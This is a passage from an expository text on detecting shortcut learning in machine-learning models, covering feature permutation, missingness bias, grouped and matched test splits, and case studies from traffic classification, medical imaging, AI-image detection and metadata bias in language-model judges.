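On an ordinary Ethernet network, a packet holds at most 1,500 bytes, and its IP header alone takes up at least 20. If a shuffle swaps the byte counts of flows A and C, it creates two impossible flows, A with a single packet of 18,100 bytes and C with 14 packets of about five bytes each.

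Suppose two networks classify all four original flows correctly. The bytes network outputs "attack" above 1,000 bytes and does not use the packet count. The packets network outputs "attack" above five packets, but its outputs on impossible rows are random because training did not determine them. Their average accuracies are as follows.

| Change to the bytes column | Bytes network | Packets network |
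|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Set to 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Set to the mean (9,581) | 50% | 75% |
| Shuffled among all four flows | 50% | 75% |
| Shuffled only between A and B, and between C and D | 100% | 100% |

Setting the bytes column to zero gives the same result for a network that depends entirely on bytes (the bytes network) and one that never needs them for a real flow (the packets network). An ordinary shuffle distinguishes the two, but still causes a false drop of 25 points for the packets network. Shuffling within similar pairs removes this false drop, but it also removes the true drop for the bytes network, which gets the right answer from either value in a pair.

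### Trustee and the VPN classifier

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, altered only the test data to check explanations of published traffic classifiers. Their tool, Trustee, trains a decision tree, called a surrogate, to copy a model's predictions. The surrogate's fidelity is how closely it agrees with the model. With the recommended settings, Trustee trains 50 trees on samples of the data, using the model's predictions as labels, and keeps the one with the highest fidelity. It then prunes this tree to its ten largest branches. It repeats this process ten times and outputs the tree that agrees most with the other nine.

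One of the classifiers was a convolutional network that identified whether traffic was sent through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel. It read the first 784 bytes of each session's capture file, which stores the recorded packets. Its designers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9% on the ISCX VPN-nonVPN dataset. Jacobs and colleagues reproduced the network, with an average F1 of 0.955, and extracted a decision tree that matched all its outputs using only bytes 49, 43 and 47.

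These bytes were informative because of how the dataset's makers saved the files. The non-VPN files all included an Ethernet header, which starts with the hardware addresses of the receiving and sending machines, while about 90% of the VPN files lacked one. The same position therefore held different information in the two classes from byte 40 onwards.

| Byte | Most VPN files | Non-VPN files |
|---|---|---|
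| 49 | Transport protocol | Fourth byte of the sender's hardware address |
| 43 | Part of the packet's length | Fourth byte of the receiver's hardware address |
| 47 | Part of the fragment offset, used to reassemble split packets | Second byte of the sender's hardware address |

The paper's text reverses the two meanings of byte 47. The order used here matches the slides for a later talk, *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2023), and fits the layout of the headers.

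The tree first checked whether byte 49 was at most 17. In VPN files, this byte gave the transport protocol, 6 for TCP or 17 for UDP. In non-VPN files, it was part of a hardware address and was usually higher, although two machines happened to have a low value there. The tree used the other two bytes to handle such exceptions, and none of these checks had anything to do with how VPN traffic behaves.

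Jacobs and colleagues then altered the test files without retraining the network.

| Bytes altered | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

For the three-byte test, the researchers made those bytes in the VPN files resemble the ones in random non-VPN files. The tree's rules would then have misclassified every VPN session, but the network's score did not change. A surrogate can evidently match all of a model's answers without using the same features. Other bytes were available to the network, including byte 23, which records the file's link type and, according to the slides, was 101 for VPN files and 1 for the rest. Byte 23 is in the range from 0 to 63 but not in the range from 32 to 63, which may explain part of the further drop.

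The drop to 0.398 is harder to interpret. In a VPN session that uses UDP, the payload starts at byte 68, so the largest range also covers 60 bytes of content. Average precision was 0.753 and average recall 0.555. If these averages weight each class by its size, a network would get almost exactly these figures by assigning nearly every session to the same class. That could happen because the network relied on the headers to separate the classes, or because altering so many bytes disrupted its predictions wherever those bytes were. Altering a block of 128 bytes later in each session would have helped separate the two explanations, since a similar drop would point to the second.

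### Changing an attack at its source

Jacobs and colleagues advise using altered traffic that is realistic and that the model ought to be able to handle. They followed this advice when testing a random forest trained on CIC-IDS2017 to recognise Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into sending back part of its memory. In the original recording, the attacker never closed the connection between requests, which made the times between the server's packets unusually long. The researchers used the same attack tool to make 1,000 new attacks, but closed the connection after each successful response. The original test data contained only about three Heartbleed examples, and the forest recognised all of them, but it missed all 1,000 new ones.

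These were real attacks, so impossible inputs can't explain the failure. However, the change affected several features at once, so it doesn't show which of them the forest needed. The surrogate tree had separated Heartbleed by the size of the largest packet in the server's responses. According to the paper, this size stayed similar in the new attacks, so the tree's main rule again described the model incompletely.

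They also altered a recording of Mirai, malware that takes over small internet-connected devices, to test a neural anomaly detector called Kitsune. Spreading out the attack's packets over time lowered Kitsune's anomaly scores to the level of benign traffic, which suggests that it relied mainly on traffic volume. But the change also gave some benign packets high scores. Kitsune computes its features from recent traffic, so changing one packet can change the features of others.

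In the editorial *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) report examining nine published network models, mainly with Trustee, and finding none they would trust outside its training data. They looked for papers with reproducible results and F1 scores close to 1, so the sample is not representative. They acknowledge that a decision tree cannot adequately copy every model.

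### Reliance or confusion

A drop in score measures reliance on a field only if the model otherwise works normally on the altered data. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) argues that shuffling often violates this condition when fields are correlated. For example, shuffling pregnancy status in medical records makes a model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The training data contain no pregnant men, so the model's predictions for them depend on how it happens to extrapolate.

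The problem appeared in simulated data where the true importance of ten features was known. Five features had the same weight, and two of those five were strongly correlated. In both random forests and neural networks, shuffling ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and frequently above a feature whose true weight was 20% larger. Linear models ranked the features correctly because a linear rule continues unchanged outside the range of the data.

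A simpler simulation shows the cause. The outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ was usually close to x₁. Random forests learned the correct relationship where there was data. In regions without data, where one feature was high and the other low, their predictions depended on both features. Shuffling x₂ therefore changed the predictions even though x₂ was irrelevant to the outcome. Predictions from different neural networks also differed from one another much more in these regions than near the data.

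Hooker and Mentch also compared methods on bicycle rental records. Temperature looked important when they shuffled its values in a trained random forest's test data, but quite unimportant when they shuffled them before training a new forest. This comparison is weaker evidence of confusion, because the new forest could have replaced temperature with a correlated field such as the season.

Images present a similar problem, since an experimenter who removes part of a picture must fill the space with something. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues blacked out small square patches of photographs and gave the altered photographs to ResNet-50, a convolutional network. As they removed more patches, its answers shifted towards a few unrelated classes that the black squares resemble, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network often changed its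 answer even when they removed the least relevant patches first. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found the bias in medical images, text and tables. In one example, a network stopped detecting a brain tumour when they masked other parts of the scan, although the tumour was still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after the alteration:

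missingness bias = Σ q(c) log[q(c)/p(c)],

where p(c) is the share of original inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q(c) is the share of altered ones. If a model answers "tumour" for half the original scans and for 10% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

This formula cannot distinguish confusion from reliance either. If a network has learned to associate 10.0.0.66 with attacks, replacing that address makes it classify traffic as benign far more often. The formula counts this shift as bias, although the shift is evidence of the reliance the experimenter wants to detect.

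### Keeping altered inputs realistic

One way to reduce confusion is to draw the field's new value from values that are plausible given the rest of the row. For numerical fields, a common method is to predict the field from the other columns, shuffle the prediction errors among the examples and add them back to the predictions. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, show that this can still produce values outside the original range. They instead convert each column to a normal distribution by rank, shuffle the errors on that scale and convert the results back, which keeps the new values within the range of the data. They prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the original ones if the converted columns are jointly normal.

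The method suits byte counts and durations better than addresses, which have no meaningful order. It also changes what the test measures. Hooker and Mentch prove that for a linear model with squared-error loss, the two kinds of shuffling give these average importances:

ordinary shuffling: 2β² × variance of the field
conditional shuffling: 2β² × variance of the field given the other fields

Here β is the field's weight in the model. If two normally distributed fields have a correlation of 0.9, knowing one leaves 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 of the other's variance. Conditional shuffling therefore gives the field 19% of the importance that ordinary shuffling does, although the weight is the same. If the other columns determine the field completely, its importance is zero. Conditional shuffling would therefore not detect that a model relied entirely on the attacker's address if the start time determined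 that address.

A different remedy is to choose realistic replacements by hand. An experimenter could resend recorded attacks from another machine, or rewrite the address throughout each flow. Raw packet headers contain checksums computed partly from the addresses, so an address that no longer fits its checksum would be a new kind of impossible input. For images, researchers can fill the gap with generated content, but Sridhar and colleagues warn that such methods can introduce artefacts.

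Some models can run with part of their input missing. Jain and colleagues removed image tiles from a vision transformer's input instead of painting them black. The transformer's predictions stayed spread across the classes, and when a prediction changed, the new one was usually still related to the picture.

Researchers can also mask random parts of the input during training so that the model is used to gaps. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches missing, it changed its answers much less often in later tests. But the retrained network is a different model and may have learned from the gaps to use more of the image, so its robustness does not show what the original network relied on. The method is most useful when experimenters plan the test before training the model that will be deployed.

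Instead of retraining the model, Sridhar and colleagues train one linear layer to turn its output on an altered input into the answer it gave on the original. This reduced missingness bias with little computation. In a test for shortcuts, however, the layer can hide the effect of removing a field that the model really used, because it learns to undo any general shift in the answers.

### Swapping the stated source of a text

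Swaps are easy with text, because an experimenter can change the stated author or date without changing any other word. Researchers have used swaps to test language models that grade or compare texts. No one trained these models on a dataset with a planted shortcut, so any preference for a particular source must come from their general training.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six language models to choose the better of two texts. They labelled one text as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950, then swapped the labels. They did the same with labels for the type of author and the author's education. The table shows their results for 100 pairs of creative texts. Each number is the percentage-point change in how often the model chose the first text when the labels were swapped.

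| Model | 2025 over 1950 | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 25 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 |

Labels for the author's gender had little effect, with changes between −6 and +4 points. These are net changes, so opposite effects on different pairs may have cancelled out. The models' written reasons did not reliably reflect the labels' influence. Claude 3 Haiku, for instance, never mentioned the dates. All six models are from 2025 or earlier, so the effect sizes may differ in current models.

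Swapping metadata holds the quality of the text constant, which is difficult in experiments on people because employers, for example, would notice the same résumé arriving repeatedly under different names. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, point out that a language model has no memory between sessions, so they could submit identical manuscripts to GPT-4o-mini repeatedly. They collected 402,500 responses while varying only the author's name, institution and field.

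Swapping also separates two effects that deletion combines. Deleting an author line removes the author's identity but also changes the form of the input, while a swap keeps the form and changes only the value. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested both on 252 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. With one small model, DeepSeek R1 8B, 19% of acceptances made without an author line became rejections when an author from a highly ranked university was added, and 23% did when the author was from a lower-ranked university. Most of these reversals therefore had little to do with the university's rank. They may reflect the presence of any author line, or how sensitive borderline decisions are to small changes in the prompt. A researcher who ran only a deletion test could have mistaken them for a strong preference about institutions.

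The swap did show, though, that all nine models favoured the higher-ranked universities. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave accepted papers a higher score under the higher-ranked university in 25% of comparisons and under the lower-ranked one in 7%, with ties in the rest. Some of the preference did not show in the final scores. Ministral 8B gave accepted papers the same whole-number score under both universities in 94% of comparisons, but when Macharla Vasu and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, the average was higher under the higher-ranked university 69% of the time.

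The cause of this preference is less certain because the researchers matched the authors' names to each university's country. A paper from MIT had an American name on it, for example, and one from Midlands State University had a Zimbabwean name. The models could therefore have responded to the name or the country as well as to the university's rank.

A label can also change how a model interprets its task. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements under ten conditions, including no stated source, "a person" and "a person from China". DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". It explained that the statement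 conflicted with the position expected of a Chinese author, so it was apparently judging whether the statement suited its author. The swap shows that the label changed the answer, but only the model's explanation suggests why, and such explanations can be unreliable.

Three of the four models agreed most with statements that had no stated source, while OpenAI's o3-mini agreed with them least. The average differences were mostly under one percentage point, but they are another reason not to treat a missing label as neutral.

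A model that gives nearly every paper the same score will pass a swap test whether or not it uses the content. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, gave two models 165 conference papers with prestigious affiliations, modest ones or none. The average scores from Qwen2.5-VL were 7.44, 7.38 and 7.43, so the affiliation made almost no difference, but the quality of the papers also made little difference. When the models were given only the text, their average scores stayed between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group of papers, while human reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear acceptances. The modest institutions were also invented, so the models could not have learned anything about their reputations.

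## Testing where the metadata no longer predicts the label

Altering a metadata field only at test time can create impossible inputs. Researchers can avoid this by leaving every example intact and choosing data in which the field no longer predicts the label. They can use a grouped split, which keeps related examples on the same side of the split, or an external test set from another network or hospital. They can also build a matched test set by selecting examples so that the suspect field has the same distribution in every class.

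Matched and external test sets can be used to test an existing model. A grouped split also changes the training data, so it requires training a new model, which may not rely on the same features as the old one.

### Recognising a flow from its TCP numbers

TCP headers can identify a flow through their sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps. When two machines open a connection, each picks a random starting number between 0 and about 4.3 billion. A packet's sequence number is the sender's starting number plus roughly the number of bytes the sender has already sent. The acknowledgement number is the equivalent count for the bytes the sender has received from the other machine. Timestamps come from a counter that rises steadily on each machine. These values change little within a short flow but usually differ greatly between flows, as in these invented packets.

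| Flow | Sequence number | Acknowledgement number | Timestamp | Website | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,100,000,001 | 812,000,001 | 55,010 | A | training |
| 1 | 3,100,000,518 | 812,004,381 | 55,042 | A | testing |
| 2 | 1,204,500,001 | 2,950,700,001 | 91,300 | B | training |
| 2 | 1,204,500,518 | 2,950,702,921 | 91,327 | B | testing |

A classifier can label both test packets correctly by matching each one to the training packet with the closest numbers, without learning anything about either website. An unrelated flow has about a one in five million chance of having both numbers within a million of a given packet's. Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, therefore call these fields implicit flow identifiers. They are useless for classifying new connections on a real network, because each connection starts with new numbers.

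### Identifying 120 websites under two splits

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on CSTNET, the public dataset of encrypted web traffic. The public version leaves out the opening messages that could contain the server's name. A model had to identify which of 120 websites a single packet came from, so random guessing would be right about 0.8% of the time. They compared a per-packet split, which shuffles individual packets, with a per-flow split, which keeps each flow's packets together.

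They tested five pre-trained traffic networks (ET-BERT, YaTC, NetMamba, TrafficFormer and netFound) and their own, Pcap-Encoder. They trained each one in two ways. In full training, every weight could change. With a frozen encoder, only a small final classifier could learn the task, so the score depended on what the network had already learned from unlabelled traffic. The table gives accuracy in percent.

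| Network | Full training, per-packet | Full training, per-flow | Frozen, per-packet | Frozen, per-flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 97.4 | 28.0 | 17.5 | 10.9 |
| YaTC | 98.2 | 36.6 | 26.8 | 15.5 |
| NetMamba | 97.4 | 40.7 | 13.5 | 8.8 |
| TrafficFormer | 86.0 | 43.7 | 53.3 | 29.7 |
| netFound | 71.0 | 39.9 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| Pcap-Encoder | 88.6 | 77.3 | 85.7 | 71.0 |

Three networks scored over 97% after full training with the per-packet split, but none of them exceeded 41% with the per-flow split. Their frozen scores were low under both splits, so they must have gained most of their ability during the final training. Pre-training contributed almost nothing to ET-BERT's high score, since a version that started from random weights reached 97.1%.

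The splits differed in more than grouping, however. For the per-flow split, Zhao and colleagues discarded training packets until every website had about the same number, but they describe the per-packet split as a plain random division. ET-BERT did better on a related task, classifying whole flows, when they kept the original, unbalanced training data. Some of the drop in the table may therefore come from the change in training data.

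### Four results for ET-BERT

Further experiments with ET-BERT kept the per-packet split and changed only the sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps, which makes it easier to see what the network had learned.

| Split | The three TCP fields | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Per-packet | Unchanged | 97.4% |
| Per-packet | Randomised in the test data only | 19.5% |
| Per-packet | Removed from training and test data | 52.2% |
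| Per-flow | Unchanged | 28.0% |

Randomising the fields in the test data lowered the trained network's score by 77.9 points, so it relied heavily on them. Implausible values are a weaker explanation for this drop than they were in the test with impossible byte counts, because each connection starts from a random sequence number, so almost any value is plausible in a new flow. The random values could still have caused errors by resembling those of a training flow from another website.

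A new network trained without the three fields reached 52.2%, so it used other features in their place. Some of these probably also identified individual flows, because accuracy was only 28.0% under the per-flow split, even with all three fields available. The network tested on randomised fields did even worse, possibly because of gradient starvation, since the TCP numbers were already enough to solve the training task.

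### The value of an address depends on the split

Zhao and colleagues also trained simpler models on hand-selected header fields. Under the per-packet split, a random forest identified the website with 98.9% accuracy and relied most on parts of the IP addresses. Without the addresses, it still scored 92.6%. The researchers attribute this to the sequence and acknowledgement numbers, which became prominent in its feature ranking. The IP checksum, which depends partly on the addresses, also ranked highly, so some information about the addresses remained after their columns were deleted.

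Under the per-flow split, removing the addresses had a much larger effect. The table gives Macro-F1 in percent.

| Model | With addresses | Without addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 78.0 | 39.4 |
| XGBoost | 82.0 | 41.3 |
| LightGBM | 82.4 | 40.6 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 68.8 | 30.5 |
| Pcap-Encoder, frozen | 63.7 | 13.0 |

Removing the addresses lowered the forest's accuracy by 6.3 points under the per-packet split and its Macro-F1 by 38.6 points under the per-flow split. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but the loss is larger under the per-flow split because sequence numbers can replace an address only when packets from the same flow are in the training data. An experimenter who removed the addresses only under the per-packet split would have badly underestimated their value to the classifier.

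Addresses remain useful under the per-flow split because a website's servers often keep the same address between visits. Addresses may be legitimate context for a classifier that monitors a few known services, but they will fail when a website moves to other servers. Zhao and colleagues let the designer decide whether to use addresses. They mention splitting by time, client or location, but did not try these splits, which would test how far the addresses carry over. Experimenters can also control how many source addresses the training and test data share.

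The addresses also explain much of Pcap-Encoder's lead. Zhao and colleagues built it from T5, a language network. They trained it to reconstruct packets and then to answer questions about packet headers, such as what the destination address is. It answered 98.2% of these questions correctly. The other networks mostly received packets with the addresses removed or randomised. When the addresses were removed from Pcap-Encoder's packets too, the frozen network's Macro-F1 fell to 13.0%, below frozen TrafficFormer's 24.0%. Removing the encrypted payload instead left its score almost unchanged at 63.6%.

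It may still be possible to classify encrypted traffic without shortcuts, despite the low per-flow scores. A fully trained netFound scored 90.8% under the per-flow split when classifying whole flows of at least five packets, even though its input excluded addresses and ports. A whole flow also contains packet sizes, directions and intervals, so the earlier task was hard partly because a single packet contains so little information.

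### Splitting by session

A per-flow split has little effect on shortcuts that all the flows in a recording share. In *Individual Packet Features are a Risk to Model Generalisation*, Kostas, Just and Lones (2024) examined intrusion detectors that classify each packet from its own fields. Ten of the 68 studies they had reviewed used such features, and most of the ten reported scores close to 100%. Scores that high are surprising for attacks such as a SYN flood, in which the attacker opens many connections without completing them. Each packet alone looks like an ordinary request, and only the missing replies reveal the attack.

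Kostas and colleagues tested fields one at a time on IoT-NID, a dataset with several recorded sessions of each attack. They trained decision trees either on a mixture of two sessions or on one session, with the other held out for testing. Most identifying fields predicted the label less well in the held-out session. The destination port was an exception for two attacks, one that floods a web server and one that guesses passwords.

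Packet size gave the most striking results. In a UDP flood, which overwhelms a machine with packets, all the attack packets in a session were the same size. The results below are for a decision tree trained on packet size in session 2.

| Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Other packets from session 2 | 100% |
| Session 4 | 100% |
| Session 3 | 3.2% |

Sessions 2 and 4 had similar packet sizes, but those in session 3 were quite different. The precision and recall for session 3 indicate that the tree gave every packet the same label, presumably benign, so it was right about only 3.2% of them. An experimenter with only sessions 2 and 4 would have concluded that the rule worked on new attacks. Roy and Minu's split by recording file had a similar limitation.

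### Splitting by patient or publisher

Medical datasets often include several images of the same patient. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* compares splits by image and by patient for a network that screens photographs of the eye for 15 diseases. Splitting by patient lowered the AUROC from 0.976 to 0.934 and Macro-F1 from 0.931 to 0.623. Some of the drop occurs because the network can no longer recognise patients, but regrouping the images also changed the mix of cases. The change in mix affects Macro-F1 more than the AUROC because Macro-F1 depends on a fixed decision threshold.

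News articles are most naturally grouped by publisher. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) studied NELA, a dataset that labels every article with its publisher's reliability rating, so an accurate article from a poorly rated site is labelled unreliable. A classifier can reproduce these labels by identifying the publisher, much as an intrusion detector can by identifying the attacker's address.

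The researchers compared a random split of articles with a split that put all of each publisher's articles in either the training data or the test data. They also repeated the random split with the reliability labels shuffled among publishers, so that the labels were unrelated to reliability. The classes were balanced, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Model and input | Random split | Unseen publishers | Random split, shuffled labels |
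|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, titles | 77.5% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| RoBERTa, titles | 85.2% | 70.4% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa, titles and text | 96.9% | 80.4% | 95.0% |

With shuffled labels, RoBERTa could reach 95.0% only by recognising publishers. The network trained on the real labels could also have learned about reliability, so this result does not prove that it did the same. But it lost 16.5 points on unseen publishers, which suggests that recognition contributed a large part of its score.

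Accuracy on unseen publishers is averaged over five splits and ranged from below 60% to over 90%, so a single split could have suggested either near failure or considerable success. Zhou and colleagues found that RoBERTa did best on publishers whose articles resembled those of training publishers with the same label. Some of the remaining 80.4% accuracy may therefore reflect similarities in style or subject that a new unreliable site might not share.

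They also tested the models on articles from each month of the following year and found no clear link between accuracy and the time since training. Date was apparently not an important shortcut for these models. Splitting by date alone would not have exposed the publisher shortcut, because the same publishers would have been in both the training and test data.

### Matching patients with and without a fracture

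Matching can remove a correlation that runs through every group. Suppose 90% of X-rays with a fracture and 40% of those without come from the same scanner. For a field with two values, a model that ranks patients by that field alone has

AUROC = ½(1 + |a − b|),

where a and b are the shares of positive and negative examples with one of the values. Here, the AUROC is ½(1 + 0.9 − 0.4), or 0.75. If the experimenter selects negative examples so that 90% of them also come from that scanner, the AUROC falls to 0.5. A model that detects fractures should still do well.

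In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to a network trained on 17,587 hip X-rays. They first showed that the network's image features predicted all 19 patient and hospital variables they examined, with an AUROC of 1.00 for the scanner model and 0.79 for whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority. The image features predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.78, but hospital variables alone did better, at 0.89.

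The test data contained 207 X-rays with a fracture. For each one, the researchers selected the most similar X-ray without a fracture, judging similarity by an increasing number of variables. They did not change the network.

| How they selected X-rays without a fracture | AUROC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables, including weight, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
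| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

After the fullest matching, the network did no better than chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58. Matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed the problem. Patients' symptoms may not fully explain the drop to 0.67, because matching on symptoms also equalised the fracture rates of the two most common scanners.

Matching could have made the task harder for any detector by selecting healthy patients who resembled patients with fractures. Badgeley and colleagues checked this with an earlier hip-fracture network by Gale and colleagues. Its AUROC was 0.99 both before and after matching. The matching was less thorough because fewer variables were available for that dataset, but the result still suggests that a detector can perform as well after matching as before.

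Differences between the two networks also suggest why the weaker one used shortcuts. Gale and colleagues trained on more fractures and enlarged the hip joint to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. Badgeley and colleagues shrank each whole X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels, then summarised the network's features in ten numbers. This may have erased fine fracture lines, leaving little beyond signs of the scanner and the patient's general appearance. The result therefore applies to this simplified model and does not show that networks generally ignore fractures.

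Patient information such as age may help a network that makes the diagnosis alone. But a radiologist who already knows the patient's age could count it twice by treating the network's score as independent evidence. In a simulation, Badgeley and colleagues combined the image score with patient variables as if the two were independent and obtained an AUROC of 0.84. A model trained on both together reached 0.86.

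### Matching file format and image size

Detectors of AI-generated images can learn to recognize how a picture was saved instead of how it was made. JPEG discards some detail, which leaves faint marks in the pixels, while PNG preserves every pixel. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found in *Fake or JPEG?* that GenImage, a large benchmark, stores natural photographs as JPEGs and generated images as PNGs. The generated images also come in a few fixed sizes, while the photographs vary in size.

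When the researchers compressed the generated test images, ResNet-50 detectors mistook many of them for natural ones. The detectors may have relied on JPEG marks, or compression may have destroyed genuine signs of generation. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers also compressed a set of uncompressed face photographs, which had no signs of generation to destroy. A detector trained on images from Midjourney, a commercial generator, classified 80.5% of these photographs as natural before compression, 94.8% after light compression, and 100% after heavy compression.

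Grommelt and colleagues tested for a size shortcut by comparing how detectors trained on equally compressed images performed on natural photographs of different sizes. A detector trained on 128 × 128 generated images did worse on very small photographs, while the Midjourney detector, trained on 1,024 × 1,024 images, did worse on large ones. Both tended to misclassify photographs close in size to the generated images they were trained on.

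They then matched the natural and generated images in the training data by compressing the generated images as JPEGs and selecting photographs with the same JPEG quality and similar dimensions. They also included equal numbers of natural and generated images of each subject. Training on images from one generator and testing on all eight gave these average accuracies.

| Detector | Original training data | Matched training data |
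|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 71.7% | 82.7% |
| Swin-T, a small vision transformer | 74.1% | 85.8% |

Matching raised accuracy even though it reduced the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000. But it lowered accuracy by about seven points for detectors trained on Stable Diffusion images and tested on images from Wukong, which produces images of the same size. Before matching, part of these detectors' success had apparently come from that shared size.

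*Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) does a related check by reporting results separately for datasets where both the real and generated images are uncompressed, so JPEG marks cannot reveal the label. The two classes can still differ in other ways. Grommelt and colleagues point out that some generators add hidden fingerprints to their images, and that the real photographs used to train a generator may differ in style from those used to train the detector.

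### Pneumonia at a third hospital

External data can reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to match, but the comparison needs care. The earlier example of a metal token on X-rays comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018). They trained a network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on images from Indiana.

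The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. At those rates, about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the images without pneumonia. By the formula for a field with two values, ranking patients by hospital alone should give an AUROC of ½(1 + 0.92 − 0.20), or 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for over 99.9% of images from these two sites.

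| Test images for the jointly trained network | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH combined | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did about as well in Indiana as it did within Mount Sinai, and better than it did within the NIH. The score fell from 0.931 to 0.815 at the new hospital because the first figure, which combined Mount Sinai and the NIH, was inflated by the network's ability to tell the two hospitals apart. Scoring each hospital separately would have revealed this without any external data.

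Networks trained at a single hospital give a clearer test of whether learning carries over to another hospital, because two networks can be compared on the same patients' images with the same labels. On Mount Sinai's images, the network trained there scored 0.802 and the one trained at the NIH scored 0.695. On the NIH's images, the NIH network scored 0.750 and the Mount Sinai network scored 0.717. The training sets still differed in size and labelling, though.

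Zech and colleagues also deliberately changed the correlation between hospital and pneumonia. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while varying each hospital's share of the cases.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC at the two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
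| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks scored at the original hospitals. In Indiana, the networks trained on unbalanced data scored lower than the one trained on balanced data. Because the researchers controlled the pneumonia rates, this is stronger evidence of a hospital shortcut than the natural comparison. However, the Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 images there showed pneumonia.

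A network trained at one hospital can still learn shortcuts from metadata. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell images from the inpatient wards and the emergency department apart without error, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. All these cues would still be present in a test at the same hospital.

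### COVID-19 and shortcuts that travel

Early COVID-19 datasets often took positive and negative X-rays from different sources, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this design with 408 positive images, mainly from publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Their networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

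A difference in what the labels meant could also have caused the drop. The published images probably showed clear signs of disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and included patients whose X-rays might look normal. To check this, DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish image as positive only when a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. Simpler models had the same problem, so network size did not explain it either.

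They then swapped the markers that show the left or right side of the body between a positive and a negative image. The network's output for each image moved towards the diagnosis associated with its new marker. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at least 996 of them had a smaller effect than the markers. For this pair of images, the shift is therefore unlikely to come from the disruption that swapping any patch would cause.

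Performance again fell sharply when DeGrave and colleagues trained on the Spanish data, where both classes came from the same region, and tested on the other dataset. The Spanish positive images came from several hospitals and the negative ones from a single hospital in an earlier period. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, an open dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This rules out sharpness and contrast as shortcuts in those three datasets, but not others such as side markers.

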